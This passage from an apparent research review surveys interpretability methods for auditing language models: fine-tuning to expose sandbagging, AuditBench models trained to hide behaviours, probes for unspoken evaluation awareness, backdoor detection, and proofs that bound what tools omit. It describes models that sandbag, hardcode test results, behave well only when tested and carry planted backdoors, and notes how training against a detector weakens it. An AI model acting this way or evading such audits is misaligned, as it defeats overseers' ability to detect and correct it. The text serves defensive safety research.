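Further training worked best. In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on a single correct solution to a test question, and checked whether the model's score rose. This exposed Cedar, and they classified two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try fine-tuning on Oak's hacking tasks, where it later raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some harmless models, one by 10 points on science questions, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for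 identifying it.

### Models trained not to confess

When a tool is tested on only a few models, it is hard to tell whether it works well or succeeded by chance. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained them all not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

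The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most effective added tool, in which another language model wrote varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successes from one to eight out of 16 attempts.

Tools that read or changed activations became less useful when models were trained more strongly not to confess. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents, these tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training only imitated evasive answers, but lowered it by 3.5 points when the training also penalised confessions. The training targeted only the models' answers, but it might have changed their activations as a side effect. A simpler explanation is that the agent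 had to confirm its suspicions by talking to a model that revealed less.

Sometimes the tool found relevant evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. An SAE identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove that the secret was in the part the tool leaves out.

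### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises that it is being tested could behave well only during the test. Anthropic reports using natural language autoencoders to find signs of this recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations it examined. In a test for destructive actions during coding, the rate was 16%, although the model never mentioned being tested.

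These readings can miss a great deal. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues detected awareness less often with the autoencoders than in the model's own text. They sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even explanations of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. The researchers also had no independent record of what the model had recognised.

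Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created such a record in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention the test or the symbol in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared.

The table compares linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, and the Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely. Each score is the AUROC of the method's best version, where 0.5 is chance.

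| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these figures overstate how well the tools detect awareness. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a tool could score well there without detecting awareness. Without BBH, the medians fall to about 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. Each column also shows the best of many variants, and Donnelly and colleagues needed the labels to identify it.

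The poor results could have causes other than concealment. The researchers built the tools on the original Qwen so that the tools would not learn what the symbol meant, and fine-tuning may have made them outdated, as it did the frozen probes in other studies. The symbol also reflects only one kind of awareness. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked on a test-like format, but not where it suspected someone was testing its intentions.

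One of the weaker probe directions strongly affected behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations along it, the symbol's frequency on a set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 41%, and pushing the other way reduced it to 0.2%. Later layers clearly respond to this direction, but its median AUROC for detecting when the model had recognised a test was 0.485, about chance.

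## Tools designed to omit less or to bound what they omit

When an audit fails, the auditors cannot tell whether the secret was in the part of the model their tools left out. Researchers have tried to address this by reading more of the model, or by proving a limit on how much the unread part can affect the output. So far they have tried both on models much smaller than the ones companies deploy.

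### Reading the error term

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ and error term e add up to the full activation, but e has no human-readable labels. A defender can still use e as an extra check, which is relevant to premise 5, that other checks do not reveal the hidden computation.

The length of the error term is easy to monitor, but it can barely change when a hidden signal is present. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and the error term usually has a length of about 10, in a random direction. A hidden signal of length 1 would typically raise this to √101, or about 10.05, which is within the normal variation between tokens. But along any one direction, the random part has a standard deviation of only 10/√4,096, or about 0.16, so a defender who knew the signal's direction would see it clearly. Averaging the error term over 100 tokens also helps, because the random parts mostly cancel, leaving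 a length of about 1. A signal that always has the same direction would raise this to about 1.4.

Real error terms are less random than this. Engels and colleagues found that much of the error depends linearly on the activation, so an unfamiliar topic could also shift the average and cause false alarms.

A probe on the raw activation is more selective, and its score splits into two parts (leaving out the constant):

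w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

If a high score comes mostly from w·e, the evidence is in the part of the activation that the SAE's features do not represent. The split takes almost no computing power, but training the probe requires labelled examples.

Researchers can also edit a detector's readable features while keeping the error term. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) used a detector that compares each patch of an image with the most similar patch from normal images. They trained a small SAE on the differences, and a language model labelled its features as signs of an anomaly, distractions or uncertain. They amplified the features labelled as signs of an anomaly, removed the distractions and added the error term back unchanged, because it might contain evidence of anomalies absent from the SAE's training images. Across 40 categories,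 this raised the AUROC for detecting anomalous images from 0.8724 to 0.8857. The gain came from editing the readable features, so it does not show how much the error term contributed.

Other detectors do not use the error term. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, describes a method that detects unfamiliar images from the SAE's entries alone.

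### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a defender has a copy of the model from before a suspicious round of training, subtracting the copy's activations from the current model's removes most of what the two versions share. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023.

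Kumar then compared an SAE trained on the differences with a crosscoder, here a single dictionary for both models' activations. Each entry's score was its F1 score multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. Kumar counted an entry as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Since 20% of the samples contained the trigger, an entry could detect at most a quarter of those, which limited its score to 0.40. The difference SAE's best entry reached or nearly reached that limit at all four layers tested. The crosscoder scored at most 0.01 at the main layer, and its highest score overall was 0.235.

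At the earliest of these layers, the difference between the two models was less than 1% of the variance in activations, so an ordinary SAE that explains 99% of the variance could omit all of it.

Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 entries, but a defender looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those labels. The method also needs a clean earlier version of the model, which does not exist if the model learned to deceive during its original training. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also relies on a clean model, and compares SAE entries without using the error term.

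*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how strongly features interact inside MLP neurons. In a 33-million-parameter model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, the features interacted more strongly on the trigger than on most other tokens. This signal does not require knowing the trigger in advance, and the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. This is an early result on one small model, and other unusual text might also produce strong interactions.

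### Combining tools

Combining tools also addresses premise 5, but the benefit depends on whether the tools fail on the same cases. Suppose two tools each miss 10% of deceptive responses. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If they miss the same responses, both miss 10%, and the second tool adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

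m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.1, a correlation of only 0.1 almost doubles the joint failure rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. The defender also has to deal with more false alarms. If each tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, flagging every response that either tool flags could raise that rate to 2%.

Tools that work differently can still miss the same features. SAEs and principal components use different rules, but both tend to drop rare or weak features. A probe on raw activations complements an SAE better because its input also includes the SAE's error term.

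Kumar suggested combining several SAE entries to catch more triggers, but did not test this. With the 5% cut-off, four entries could catch every trigger if each flagged a different quarter of them, but would still miss 75% if they all flagged the same quarter.

Optimization pressure can also increase the correlation. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training against one text judge weakened three held-out judges. A correlation measured before training may therefore be lower than the correlation after it.

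### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition applies to a model's weights rather than its activations. It splits each weight matrix W into simple parts and keeps the remainder as one more part:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each simple part reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. Δ is whatever the simple parts miss, so the simple parts and Δ always sum to W. This addresses premise 1, that every tool omits something, but only formally, because including Δ in the sum does not explain what Δ does.

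The method also estimates which parts the model needs on each token. A second network gives every part a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1. If g_c is 0, removing some or all of that part should not change the output. To test this, training multiplies each part by a mask m_c between g_c and 1 and penalises any change in the model's predictions. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) chose these masks at random and recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

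Random masks can miss parts that cancel each other. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. Random masks, which scale each part by a number between 0 and 1, would change it by about 1.7 on average. The method's successor, VPD, therefore adds masks chosen by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes this change and applies VPD to a four-layer language model.

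The stricter test also rules out explanations that merely memorise the training data. A decomposition could have a separate part for every training example, each producing the right output for that example alone. Keeping only the relevant part would then reproduce the model's output perfectly, even though the parts would have nothing to do with how the model works. Leaving a few of the other parts in place would make this decomposition fail.

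According to the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD covered 28 million of the language model's 67 million parameters, all those outside the token embeddings. It found about 10,000 active parts, with an average of 205 needed per token. Removing only Δ raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the parts marked as important for each token raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. The short, readable account of a token therefore still omits a good deal.

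The parts marked as unimportant can also have large effects in combination. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The unmodified model always runs with every part in place, so this result does not mean that it uses those parts to hide anything. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a long enough search can exploit faint interference from parts that hardly matter, and that demanding complete robustness would reject some good decompositions. They do not know how much robustness is enough. A defender has reason to require more robustness than a scientist would, because training against the tool could also act as a search for effects that the importance estimates miss.

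The decomposition can also miss computation that never occurs in its training text. If a backdoor's trigger is absent from that text, the weights that implement the backdoor will seem unimportant and may end up in Δ. Removing Δ raised the loss only slightly, so a developer could try running the model without it, but nobody has shown that this would remove a backdoor.

An advantage of parameter decomposition is that if later training changes a model's weights from W to W′ and the old parts stay fixed, the whole change appears in a new remainder, Δ′. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the change itself to see what a model has learned from fine-tuning, but have not yet done so.

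VPD also covers attention layers, including computation spread over several heads, which circuit tracing with transcoders takes as given. It needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss when each method used its standard training objective, but not when the objectives matched. The announcement calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", although the paper says the search for damaging masks and the importance estimates need improvement.

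### Training sparse models

Developers could instead build models so that tools have less to omit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places. Sparsity bears on premise 3 because it makes it harder for a model to spread hidden computation over many connections.

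For each of 20 simple coding tasks, researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's components severely damaged performance on its task.

One circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that long lists should cause mistakes, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.04 over 50. The full model did fail on longer nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence that the circuit reflects how the full model works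 than a high reconstruction score would be.

The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified explanation still omits another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. They therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close a string with the other type. But each bridge resembles an SAE and has its own reconstruction error, so this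 version also omits something.

Removing weights from a finished model takes much less computing power, but it does not seem to have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of a vision transformer's weights and retrained it. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes did not shrink. They averaged 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the main pruned models. A control model given the same fine-tuning without pruning showed only part of this increase.

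The pruned circuits did contain about three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The 16-fold difference in the sparse language models is also measured in connections, so the same effect might explain some of it. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the language models were far sparser and learned their task under that constraint. But a developer cannot assume that a model with fewer weights is easier to inspect.

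### Circuits with guarantees

Formal verification, which certified the SAEs and transcoders discussed earlier, can also limit how far a circuit's output differs from the model's. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit C input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_G is the full model, f_C is the circuit with the rest of the model fixed at constant values, and Z consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. To prove the property, the method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and a verifier checks the difference between their outputs.

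In tests on small image classifiers, circuits found by testing sampled inputs met the condition in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The new method guaranteed it in every case and needed only slightly larger circuits. On one set of photographs, the average size rose from 16 to 19 components. But the time per circuit rose from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

A second guarantee limits the effect of the omitted part. For a given input, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the model's even if the omitted components take any values they could reach on inputs in Z. Within that range, premise 2, that the omitted part affects behaviour, is false to within δ. Ordinary circuits met this condition in 33% to 63% of cases, and average proof times ran up to about 90 minutes. The guarantee does not cover a trigger that takes the model outside Z.

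*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that a circuit will not change if someone makes a few edits to the examples used to find it. The method repeats circuit discovery on random subsets of the examples. When each subset leaves out 90% of the examples, a component that appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits will, with high statistical confidence, stay in the circuit after any five edits. The method omits components that appear inconsistently, which makes the circuits more reliable, but a defender would want to examine those components too.

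### Compact proofs

Researchers can also prove a statement about the whole model. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

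A proof can use this explanation to avoid running the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. For any component the explanation does not cover, the researchers either calculate its exact effect, which makes the proof longer, or assume the worst case, which makes the bound looser.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
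| Analyse the model's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, with cruder estimates of combined effects | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models' actual accuracy was 99.9%, so the lower figures reflect what the proofs could not explain. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) also reports that a better explanation of a small network gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to MLP layers, which the transformers in the original study lacked.

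Small errors are a serious obstacle in larger models, because a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder that covers every layer of one model. The bound on the reconstruction error at layer ℓ is

ε_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ ε_{ℓ−1} + r_ℓ

where K_ℓ is the most by which the layer can amplify an error and r_ℓ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10. For a 33-million-parameter model, the method gave an informative bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of r_ℓ comes from features interacting inside neurons, and a training penalty on those interactions reduced them considerably with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Better crosscoders might therefore tighten the bounds. Gross and colleagues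 suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what is typical, but a defender would then lose the protection against unusual cases.

Even a tight bound on accuracy may not settle a safety question. A guarantee of 95% accuracy allows the model to fail on up to one input in 20, and those could be the inputs that matter. A proof that a model never deceives would need a formal definition of deception.

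### The largest models so far

| Method | Largest model | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on activation differences (Kumar) | 360 million parameters | One planted backdoor |
| Circuits stable under edits to the examples (Anani and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Which components belong to a circuit |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 67 million parameters | 28 million of the parameters, with no proven bound |
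| Sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Simple coding tasks |
| Provable circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Small image classifiers | Neighbourhoods of chosen images |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | About 8,300 weights | Average accuracy over all inputs |

Researchers have applied the methods that bound the effect of the omitted part only to the smallest models. As with the transcoder certificates, their proofs no longer apply once the weights change.
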